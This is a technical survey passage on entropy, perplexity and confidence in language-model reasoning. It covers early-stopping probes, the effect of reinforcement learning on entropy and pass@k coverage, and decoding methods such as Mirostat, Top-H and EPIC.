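Another probe uses less compute and doesn't require the model to produce an answer. Reasoning models write a special marker between their thinking and their answer. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) appends this marker to the unfinished trace, usually followed by "Final answer:", and computes the entropy of the next token. The model then continues the original trace without the added text. Each probe takes about as much compute as generating one extra token.

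Wang and colleagues stop the trace when this entropy becomes stable. After each paragraph, they update a moving average M and a moving variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + α·H

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

H is the new entropy, and α, typically 0.2, sets how quickly old values lose influence. After a correction for the starting values, the rule stops the trace when V falls below a threshold. CUSUM requires entropy to be low, but this rule only requires it to stop changing, so it would also end a trace whose entropy settled at 1 nat, even though the model would still be uncertain about how its answer begins.

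On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the method used 12 to 22 percent fewer tokens than giving every question the same token limit, without lowering accuracy. No trace could exceed 10,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues compared their method with traces that the models finished on their own, which averaged up to 22,613 tokens on one benchmark. Because the baselines differ, the saving doesn't show that the method is better than CUSUM. A fair comparison would require running both rules on the same traces.

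The entropy of one token can also misrepresent the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit and splits its probability between 204 and 210, the first digit has zero entropy. Wang and colleagues mention a related weakness in tasks with long outputs, such as writing code, where the first token gives little information about the rest. On GPQA-Diamond questions the model couldn't solve, the entropy often never settled and the method used the whole token limit. Their results for that benchmark include only questions the model eventually solved.

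The method works even when a different model does the measuring, so it can be used on closed models with readable traces. Measurements from a 1.5-billion-parameter model could be used to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Wang and colleagues used a local 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saved at least a minute on each of three AIME 2025 questions.

Token entropy inside the trace was much noisier than the entropy after the marker and had no clear relation to accuracy.

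### Token entropy along the trace

Averaging entropy within each step removes some of that noise. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, computed the mean token entropy of each step in AIME 2025 traces. On average, entropy in correct traces fluctuated at first, leveled off, and then fell smoothly to near zero. In incorrect traces, it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes that never resolved.

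The hypothesis in the title comes from psycholinguistics and holds that speakers spread information evenly to make listening easier. Gwak and colleagues rescaled each trace's step entropies to run from 0 to 1, then tested two kinds of evenness. A trace is globally uniform if its entropies have low variance over the whole trace, and locally uniform if entropy rarely jumps between neighboring steps. They counted a change as a jump if it was more than three standard deviations from the trace's mean change. Correct traces tended to be locally uniform but globally uneven, as one would expect if entropy starts high and declines gradually.

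They then sampled five traces per question and used these measures to choose one. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Average of all traces | Lowest mean entropy | Fewest jumps | Highest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40 | 48 | 53 | 52 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 | 34 | 39 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 60 | 69 | 70 |

Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps improved on the average in all three models, but it wasn't always the best method. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, it reached 69 percent, while self-certainty, the measure related to DeepConf's token confidence, reached 73 percent.

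Trace length may account for some of these gains. A trace with more steps has more chances to jump, so choosing the fewest jumps favors short traces, which are more often right. The three baselines in the comparison don't include choosing the shortest trace. The smooth final decay could occur simply because traces that end normally often restate their results, and restated text has low entropy. Traces that run out of tokens don't reach the restatement.

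Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, look at changes between neighboring tokens and report that correct traces have more frequent and larger drops. They turn this into a training reward. Each drop beyond a small tolerance ε counts towards a score for a trace of T tokens:

score = Σ max(H(t − 1) − H(t) − ε, 0) / ln(T + 1)

A trace gets the bonus only if its final answer is right, because otherwise a model could learn to produce entropy drops in wrong solutions. Jiang and colleagues regard a drop as a moment when the model commits to something, not as proof that the step is correct.

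This score doesn't measure the smooth decline that Gwak and colleagues describe. If entropy falls steadily from 2 nats to 0 over 1,000 tokens, each drop is about 0.002 nats, below the tolerance of 0.01, and the score is zero. If entropy instead alternates between 2 and 0, the 500 drops add up to 995 nats and the score is 144. Entropy can't keep dropping unless it rises in between, so a high score mostly reflects many forking tokens. Both findings can be true, because averaging over a step hides token-to-token changes.

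### When a late fall means the model has reached a conclusion

Token entropy also falls when a model copies a table or enters a loop, so a late fall suggests that the model has reached a conclusion only if the answers elicited at successive points settle too. If those answers still vary while token entropy is near zero, the model is either doing routine work or stuck. If they have settled and token entropy still rises in places, the model is probably checking or rewording its solution. A model can still enter a loop after its answers settle, as the Phi-4 models did.

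The fall in entropy also has to last for many probes, because in most traces the R1 model became uncertain again after its first confident reading. The answers must also have varied earlier. If the model gives the same answer from the first probe on, there is no fall to interpret, and the model may have committed early to a wrong path.

A fall that meets these conditions is good evidence that the model has reached a conclusion, which may still be wrong. Among the R1 model's AIME 2025 traces with one clean transition, 25 percent ended in a wrong answer. The true share may be higher, because the accuracies in this breakdown imply an overall accuracy of 62 percent, while Xu and colleagues elsewhere report 41 percent for the same model and benchmark. Wrong traces that became confident averaged 19,210 tokens, compared with 7,516 for right ones. Stopping the wrong traces early saved a fifth of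 their tokens but corrected none of their answers.

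## Entropy before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually lowers a model's entropy. This may be because the model has learned to assign more probability to correct steps, or because it has stopped producing alternative approaches that would sometimes have worked. Both can happen in the same training run, and mean entropy doesn't show how much each contributed.

RLVR rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check, which makes correct answers more likely on a single attempt. To find out what happens to the alternatives, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary average accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all in 256 attempts. Drawing exactly k responses gives a noisy estimate, so one usually draws a larger number n, counts the c correct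 ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four responses is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

### Accuracy and coverage during training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, sampling eight responses per problem. They tested the trained model on those problems and on 821 others. The table gives percentages.

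| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On unseen problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Entropy typically falls throughout such a run, so falling entropy can accompany mostly gains early in training and mostly losses later.

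The pattern was similar for other models and for programming and visual problems. RL-trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but their base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128.

With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25.

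### The matched-entropy test

The trained model may have lost coverage because its attempts are too much alike. If low entropy at the usual temperature were the only cause, raising the temperature should restore the coverage. Yue and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained version of it. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model had an output entropy of 0.22 nats at temperature 0.6. They raised its temperature to 0.9, which increased its entropy to 0.47 nats, about the same as the base model's at 0.6.

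The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, presumably at larger values of k, since RL-trained models score higher at k = 1. Yue and colleagues conclude that reduced entropy accounts for only part of the loss of coverage.

The test rules out the idea that the two models differ only in their average randomness. Lost exploration could still be the cause, because a higher temperature doesn't restore randomness where training removed it. Suppose the base model gives two approaches probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and training changes them to 99 and 1. At temperature 0.6, the base model takes the second approach 34 percent of the time, and the trained model takes it 0.05 percent of the time. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 increases this to only 0.6 percent. Most of the entropy that the higher temperature adds would then come from other positions,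 including choices of wording.

Truncation could make this worse. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95 in their main experiments. If they also used it here, the sampler would have removed the second approach at both temperatures. A stricter test would compare the two models' entropies at the same forks instead of over whole responses.

Concentrating probability on correct answers doesn't have to reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues prove that if training raised the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor and lowered the probability of wrong ones, pass@k could not fall for any k. But actual training samples only a few responses per question. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92 percent of groups of eight responses will contain no correct solution to reinforce, and updates from other problems may make the solution even rarer.

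In line with this, Yue and colleagues got a higher pass@128 when they sampled 32 responses per problem instead of eight. But that training run lasted only 220 steps, and shorter training may itself preserve coverage.

### Token entropy and answer entropy

Entropy can also rise as a model becomes more skilled. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time, and training multiplies its odds of being right by nine. The model is then right half the time, and the entropy over the two outcomes, right and wrong, rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. If training multiplies the odds by nine again, the model is right 90 percent of the time and the entropy falls back to 0.33 nats.

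*The Invisible Leash?* measured token entropy and answer entropy before and after RLVR, using 32 responses per question at temperature 0.6. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reference model → RL-trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → ProRL | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
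| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell in every case, but token entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO-32B. Of the two 7B models, Skywork has lower token entropy but slightly higher answer entropy.

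Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls because the answer accounts for very little of a trace's total entropy. Since a complete trace determines its final answer, that total splits into two parts:

H(trace) = H(answer) + H(trace | answer)

The left side is the expected sum of the token entropies if the tokens are sampled from the same distribution used to compute their entropies. For ProRL, that sum is roughly 0.52 × 6,479, or 3,400 nats, of which the answer accounts for 0.66 nats. Nearly all the token entropy therefore comes from variation among texts that reach the same answer.

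Much of that text can vary without changing the reasoning. Suppose a model chooses among four equally likely phrasings at ten points in a solution and always reaches the same answer. Its total token entropy is 13.9 nats, and its answer entropy is zero. Another model's wording is predictable except at one point, where it picks a right or a wrong method with equal probability. Its total token entropy is only 0.69 nats, but its answers are split evenly.

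Answer entropy doesn't measure variety of reasoning either, because two different proofs can end in the same answer. Checking whether a model still uses several methods requires comparing the solutions themselves.

ProRL's higher mean also partly reflects its shorter traces. The same rough multiplication gives about 4,600 nats per trace before training and 3,400 after, so total entropy per trace fell even though the mean rose. Training may have removed low-entropy text, such as repetition. This can't explain the result for DAPO-32B, whose traces became more than three times as long.

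These models also lost some coverage. Wu and colleagues gave a later version of ProRL and its reference model at least 1,024 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. ProRL solved 48 questions that the reference model never solved, but never solved 175 that the reference model did. If these differences were due to chance alone, the two numbers would be about equal.

Further training doesn't necessarily cause this loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, by imitating written solutions and with DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8 percent and the imitation model 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2 percent, the imitation model 66.9 percent, and the original model 63.2 percent.

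### Perplexity under the base model

Pass@k shows whether a base model can reach the right answer, but not whether it would reason the way the RL-trained model does. To test this, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME 2024 problems, then computed the base model's perplexity on them. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that the reasoning paths of RL-trained models already exist in the base model.

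The pass@k results are better evidence than low perplexity that the base model can solve these problems. A model that favors likely tokens will write text with low perplexity, just as greedy decoding does. Perplexity is also averaged over all the tokens, so one rare step barely changes it, just as one mistake barely does. If the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises by less than 1 percent, yet the base model would take that step only about once in 10,000 attempts.

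Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, interpret high perplexity as a sign of new solution paths. Their method changes a penalty that many training runs use to keep the model close to a reference model. The main version, called Branch, multiplies the reference probability of each token by

q = 1 + 0.3 · max(H − 1.2, 0)

where H is the token entropy at that position. Where the entropy is 2.2 nats, tokens count as 1.3 times as probable, so the penalty discourages them less. Two other versions vary the factor at random (Random) or favor tokens with high surprisal (Token).

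Lee, Kang and Hwang chose two AIME geometry problems and sampled 64 responses to each from the base model, the three SAGE models and a model trained with GRPO. The SAGE models produced more responses with very high perplexity under the base model. The researchers take this as evidence that the SAGE models still use rare ways of reasoning.

But unusual wording, errors and nonsense also raise perplexity. According to the paper, surprisal can be high even when a model merely paraphrases the same reasoning. The Token and Random models also had more high-perplexity responses, yet the Token model's average pass@1 over three benchmarks was 25.2 percent, below the 26.6 percent of ordinary GRPO. A more convincing analysis would keep only the correct high-perplexity responses and check whether their methods differ from those of the base model.

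The coverage results modestly support the claim for the Branch version. Its average pass@256 was 72.9 percent, compared with 71.4 for GRPO and 70.8 for the base model. Standard deviations on individual benchmarks were about 1 to 4 points. On Minerva, pass@256 fell from 57.2 percent to 47.7 with GRPO and 48.3 with the Branch version.

In the same paper, a keyword search found proof by contradiction in 3.3 percent of the Branch model's correct AIME solutions and 0.8 percent of GRPO's. This is more direct evidence than perplexity that the models reason differently, although a keyword search can miss arguments and doesn't check whether they are valid.

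Perplexity is more informative when the text stays the same and only the scoring model changes. Wu and colleagues scored traces by Claude Sonnet 4 under the base model and then under ProRL, and found that perplexity changed in line with which questions the model could solve. It rose from 1.70 to 2.12 on AIME 2024 questions that ProRL could no longer solve, and fell from 1.65 to 1.38 on olympiad questions that only ProRL solved.

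### The branching factor

The branching factor expresses the same narrowing as a number of choices. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

B = exp( H(Y) / N )

where H(Y) is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. A tree with B equally likely branches at each of N steps would have the same total entropy. A branching factor of 1 means that the model always writes the same text.

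Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor B from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, because it isn't possible to list every output. They averaged the token entropies for short outputs and used the mean surprisal for long ones, since the two averages converge as the text gets longer. B is therefore close to the perplexity of the model's own samples when outputs are long.

Alignment training typically reduced the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models by a factor of 2 to 5 compared with their base versions. Alignment training here means instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. At the start of the output, the reduction could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, which corresponds to a fall in entropy from 2.5 to 0.2 nats. Entropy was measured after top-p truncation at 0.9, so the exact ratios depend on that setting.

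These figures describe alignment training, not RLVR. In the matched-entropy test, the AMC23 entropies of 0.47 and 0.22 nats correspond to branching factors of 1.60 and 1.25. This is a much smaller narrowing, although the models and sampling settings differ.

Much of the narrowing from alignment seems to come from how a response begins. When Yang and colleagues gave a base model a short opening in the style of an aligned model, its branching factor also dropped quickly. They suggest that the base model already contains these predictable continuations and that alignment steers it towards them. If so, a low branching factor partly reflects a standard style of response and is weak evidence of whether the model can still reason in different ways.

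### Does higher reward require lower entropy?

Some researchers describe training as an exchange in which the model gives up entropy for reward. The best-known version comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. As *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) explains, they fitted the relation between reward R and mean token entropy H with

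R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are positive constants for a given setup. Since exp(H) is an effective number of choices, the formula says that reward falls by a for each additional choice. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and the reward can rise no further than b − a.

According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, the experiments covered eleven models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain. The formula gives the same two figures for a model that starts at 0.3 nats. But a good fit doesn't show that lower entropy caused the gain, since any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off will follow a similar curve.

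The relation also describes runs without entropy control, but Cui, Zhang and colleagues got better results by controlling entropy. Their method restrains updates on tokens that combine high probability with high advantage, because these updates reduce entropy most. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 percent for a 7B model and 6.4 percent for a 32B model.

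In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to about that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed that of the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon leveled off. Higher accuracy therefore did not require a lasting loss of entropy in this model.

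They also found no consistent correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, and 0.63 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and likewise finds that entropy doesn't predict their ranking. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model solved 71.0 percent of MATH-500 with greedy decoding, compared with 77.2 percent for DAPO, the best result. Cui, Zhang and colleagues designed Clip-Cov to preserve entropy, but at the same model size its accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, as responses ran to the token limit and almost none contained a final answer in the required format.

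### How training settings change entropy

Some of the fall in entropy comes from clipping. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. If a token in a good response has already gained more than a set percentage, usually 20 percent, GRPO stops raising its probability. A token that starts at 0.01 therefore stops at about 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 11 percent, so the limit never affects it. The upper limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which narrows the distribution.

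Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 percent, which prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount made the collapse worse because it let rare tokens in bad responses lose more probability.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the clip-low limit raises entropy and the clip-high limit lowers it even when the rewards are random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a fall in entropy during such training can't be a sign that the model has become better at finding them.

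In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in models that learn to write shorter traces. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, giving no reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. With the usual upper clipping limit, entropy collapsed. With a higher limit, entropy fell at first and then rose. Clipping affected only about 1 percent of tokens, but many of those were typical forking tokens such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

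Shorter traces therefore don't require a narrower distribution. The full DLER method, which also changes how training calculates advantages and selects problems, shortened responses by more than 70 percent without losing accuracy.

### Confidence after training

Lower entropy can become a worse guide to which answers are right even when it comes with higher accuracy. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made both correct and incorrect responses more probable and narrowed the gap between them. Rewarding entropy during training weakened this effect, and penalizing entropy strengthened it. Because they changed the entropy term deliberately, this is better evidence that entropy affects overconfidence than a correlation would be.

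Some methods reward confidence directly. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the only reward is the negative of a response's mean token entropy, so training needs no reference answers. This can work if the model's confident responses are already more likely to be correct, because training makes those responses more common. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, this reward can't correct the error and may reinforce it.

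The reward also favors repetition loops, because they have low entropy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) warns that this could push a model into a collapsed state.

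## Decoders that steer perplexity or entropy

Low entropy can accompany a repetitive loop, and very high entropy can turn text into nonsense. If the best text lies in between, a decoder should be able to improve its output by keeping perplexity or entropy in that range. Mirostat (2020) steers toward a fixed perplexity, Top-H (2025) limits the entropy of the candidate set, and EPIC (2026) matches the entropy of the model's outputs to that of a reference.

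### Very likely text is often poor

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts in which the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continued the opening of a news article for 30 tokens. Ratings rose with the text's log-probability up to −58.09, a mean surprisal of 1.94 nats or a perplexity of about 7, then fell. A continuation at −14, a perplexity of 1.6, copied from its prompt, while one at −74, a perplexity of about 12, was reasonable. The exact turning point is uncertain because each value on the curve averages only five texts.

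Zhang and colleagues then built a decoder that rejects any text more likely than the turning point and favors the most likely of the rest. It did worse than temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, probably in part because a single limit doesn't suit every prompt. The limit rejected nearly half of the samples for some prompts and almost none for others. Text quality also depends on more than likelihood, since raters preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7 to plain samples with the same log-probability.

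### How Mirostat works

Mirostat, which Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues introduced in *Mirostat* (2020), adjusts its candidate set after every token to keep the average surprisal near a target. It measures surprisal in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so a target of 3 bits corresponds to 2.08 nats and a perplexity of 2³ = 8. The simpler of its two main versions works as follows:

1. Choose a target τ and set the cut-off μ to 2τ.
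2. Remove every token whose surprisal exceeds μ, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token.
3. Compute the error e, which is the surprisal of the drawn token minus τ.
4. Replace μ with μ − ηe, where η sets the size of the correction, and return to step 2.

The cut-off therefore tightens after a surprising token and loosens after a predictable one. The table shows three steps with τ = 3 and η = 0.5, where η is large to make the changes visible.

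| Step | Cut-off (bits) | Lowest probability kept | Probability of token drawn | Surprisal (bits) | Error | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.6% | 50% | 1.0 | −2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.0 | +3.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.2% | 99.9% | 0.0 | −3.0 | 7.0 |

The other version assumes that token probabilities follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It uses this assumption to convert the cut-off into a value of k for top-k sampling. Basu and colleagues found that the two versions performed almost identically. Basing the correction on the average surprisal of the text so far worked much worse, which they attribute to abrupt changes in surprisal from one token to the next.

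### Boredom and confusion

Mirostat is meant to prevent two failures that Basu and colleagues saw in longer texts from a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. With a small k or p, perplexity fell as the text grew and the model began to repeat itself, which they call the boredom trap. With a large k or p, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap.

In one example, top-p sampling at 0.4 led the model to repeat a sentence about a cipher, with an average surprisal of 1.47 bits. Sampling without truncation produced nonsense, with an average of 6.34 bits. Mirostat kept the average close to its target over 900 tokens, but at a low target of 1.8 bits, the model still repeated a sentence about a naval project. Repetition depended mostly on the average surprisal, whichever sampling rule was used, and repeated sentences largely disappeared above about 2.5 bits.

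Basu and colleagues also asked 43 people to rate texts generated at 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits. The 3-bit texts scored best for fluency, coherence and overall quality. Three bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8, close to the turning point of about 7 in the crowdworker study, although the two studies used different sizes of GPT-2. But every participant read the same nine texts, all based on one passage, so a single unusually good or bad text could have affected the result. Top-p texts with the same average surprisal got similar ratings, which suggests that the level of surprisal mattered more than the feedback that maintained it.

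The best-rated perplexity was also far below that of the human continuation of the passage, which had an average surprisal of 5.29 bits, or a perplexity of 39. A small model probably can't write coherently at that perplexity, so its best value may reflect its own limits as much as a general property of good text. All of these tests used GPT-2 on open-ended text, where many continuations are acceptable, so they don't show that a mathematical solution has a best perplexity.

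### Top-H and the entropy of the candidate set

Top-H has no fixed target. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, instead limit the entropy of the candidate set to a share α of the model's entropy at the same position:

H(q) ≤ α · H(p)

Here p is the model's distribution, and q is p rescaled over the candidate set. The goal is to find the set within this limit that changes the model's distribution least, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence provably depends only on the total probability of the tokens kept, so the best set is the one with the highest total probability.

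Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Top-H approximates it by adding tokens from most to least likely and stopping before the entropy exceeds the limit. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared this shortcut with an exhaustive search over the 15 most likely tokens on 20 prompts. The shortcut kept almost as much probability as the best set the search found.

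They set α to 0.4 because it gave the best balance of creativity and coherence on 50 general prompts. The next table shows the effect on five invented distributions.

| Model's distribution | Entropy (nats) | Limit (nats) | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10 equally likely tokens | 2.30 | 0.92 | 2 |
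| 100 equally likely tokens | 4.61 | 1.84 | 6 |

Top-H is therefore greedy at any fork with only two options, because keeping both would leave the entropy unchanged, which is above the limit. Real distributions also have a long tail of unlikely tokens, which raises the model's entropy and with it the limit, so the decoder may keep both options.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared Top-H with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25 percent.

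| Model | Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GSM8K, Top-H | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GPQA, Top-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 55.6 | 66.8 | 72.6 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 9.1 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 67.9 | 48.9 | 76.4 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 23.8 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 28.6 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
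| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2.7 | 13.7 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 28.8 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 1 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 1.5 | 67.3 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 30.8 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 2 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | – | – | – | 43.8 | 45.8 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | – | – | – | 41.7 | 42.4 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | – | – | – | 34.2 | 39.3 | 45.3 |

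On GSM8K, Top-H had the best score in eight of nine comparisons. The abstract reports a gain of 25.63 points on creative writing, but that figure matches the GSM8K gap between Top-H and min-p for Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2. Top-H solved only 39.4 percent of the problems at that temperature. The min-p results for this model are also odd, since accuracy rose by 9 points between temperatures 1 and 1.5, then fell sharply at 2.

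The GPQA scores of the three small models are too close to chance to rank the decoders reliably. The 70-billion-parameter model gives better evidence because Top-H scored 5 to 6 points higher than min-p at all three temperatures.

None of these comparisons includes greedy decoding. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), the paper that introduced min-p, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.9 percent on GSM8K and 29.0 percent on GPQA with greedy decoding. In separate runs with the same benchmark setup, Top-H at temperature 1 scored 76.4 and 29.2 percent. Top-H therefore seems to reduce the accuracy lost to random sampling on GSM8K without making the model reason better than it does with greedy decoding.

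A test of different values of α supports this. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA at temperature 1.5. With α = 0.1, the candidate set averaged 1.01 tokens, which is almost greedy decoding, and accuracy was 30.9 percent. With α = 0.4, the set averaged 3.5 tokens and accuracy was 30.6 percent. With α = 0.9, it averaged 59 tokens and accuracy was 27.0 percent, so larger sets brought no clear benefit on these questions.

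Lower entropy doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Top-b* (2026) tests another decoder that narrows the candidate set. On GPQA, this decoder had the lowest average entropy, 0.158 compared with 0.182 for top-k. Its accuracy was 22.9 percent and top-k's was 23.3 percent, both below chance.

### Why high temperatures favor some rules

The results at high temperatures depend on whether the decoder applies temperature before truncation. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.999 and 150,000 wrong tokens share the rest evenly. At temperature 2, the leading token's probability falls to about 0.075. Top-p sampling at 0.9 then draws a wrong token 92 percent of the time. Truncating first would have removed every wrong token.

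Top-H also has trouble with this distribution. The model's entropy rises to 11.3 nats, so its entropy limit rises to 4.5 nats. The decoder keeps nearly 9,000 wrong tokens and draws one of them about 42 percent of the time, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the leading token. Real tails are less flat, but the example shows a weakness in Top-H, since its limit depends on the tail it is supposed to remove.

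*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, truncates before it applies temperature by default, which avoids much of this problem. Top-p's collapse in the Top-H table therefore doesn't show how top-p would perform in such a program. A later section covers Top-H in coding agents at high temperatures.

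### Entropy over whole outputs

Mirostat and Top-H choose each token without accounting for how uncertain the following text will be. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied how that uncertainty builds up. They call a model calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its mean surprisal on human text. In base models with up to 72 billion parameters, entropy rose as the generated text grew longer, while surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Calibration improved only slightly with model size on stories and encyclopedia articles, and more on code.

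Cao and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to accumulated errors. A model occasionally writes an unlikely token, then has to continue from unfamiliar text, where it is less certain. Truncation reduces the problem but also excludes some tokens that people would use. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy, and in the largest tuned models entropy becomes too low. Cao and colleagues prove that a decoder could correct entropy without increasing surprisal on human text if it could predict how uncertain the model would be about the text following each candidate token. Their procedure is too slow for practical use.

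Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, offer a faster method based on a similar idea. Their decoder, EPIC, changes the probability of each candidate token v to

q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(−α · F(v))

where F(v) is the expected entropy of the next few tokens if the decoder chooses v. The calibration test looks four tokens ahead. This α is unrelated to the one in Top-H and can be positive or negative. Suppose candidate A has a probability of 0.6 and a future entropy of 0.5 nats, while B has 0.4 and 3 nats. With α = 0.2, A's probability rises to 0.71. With α = −0.2, it falls to 0.48.

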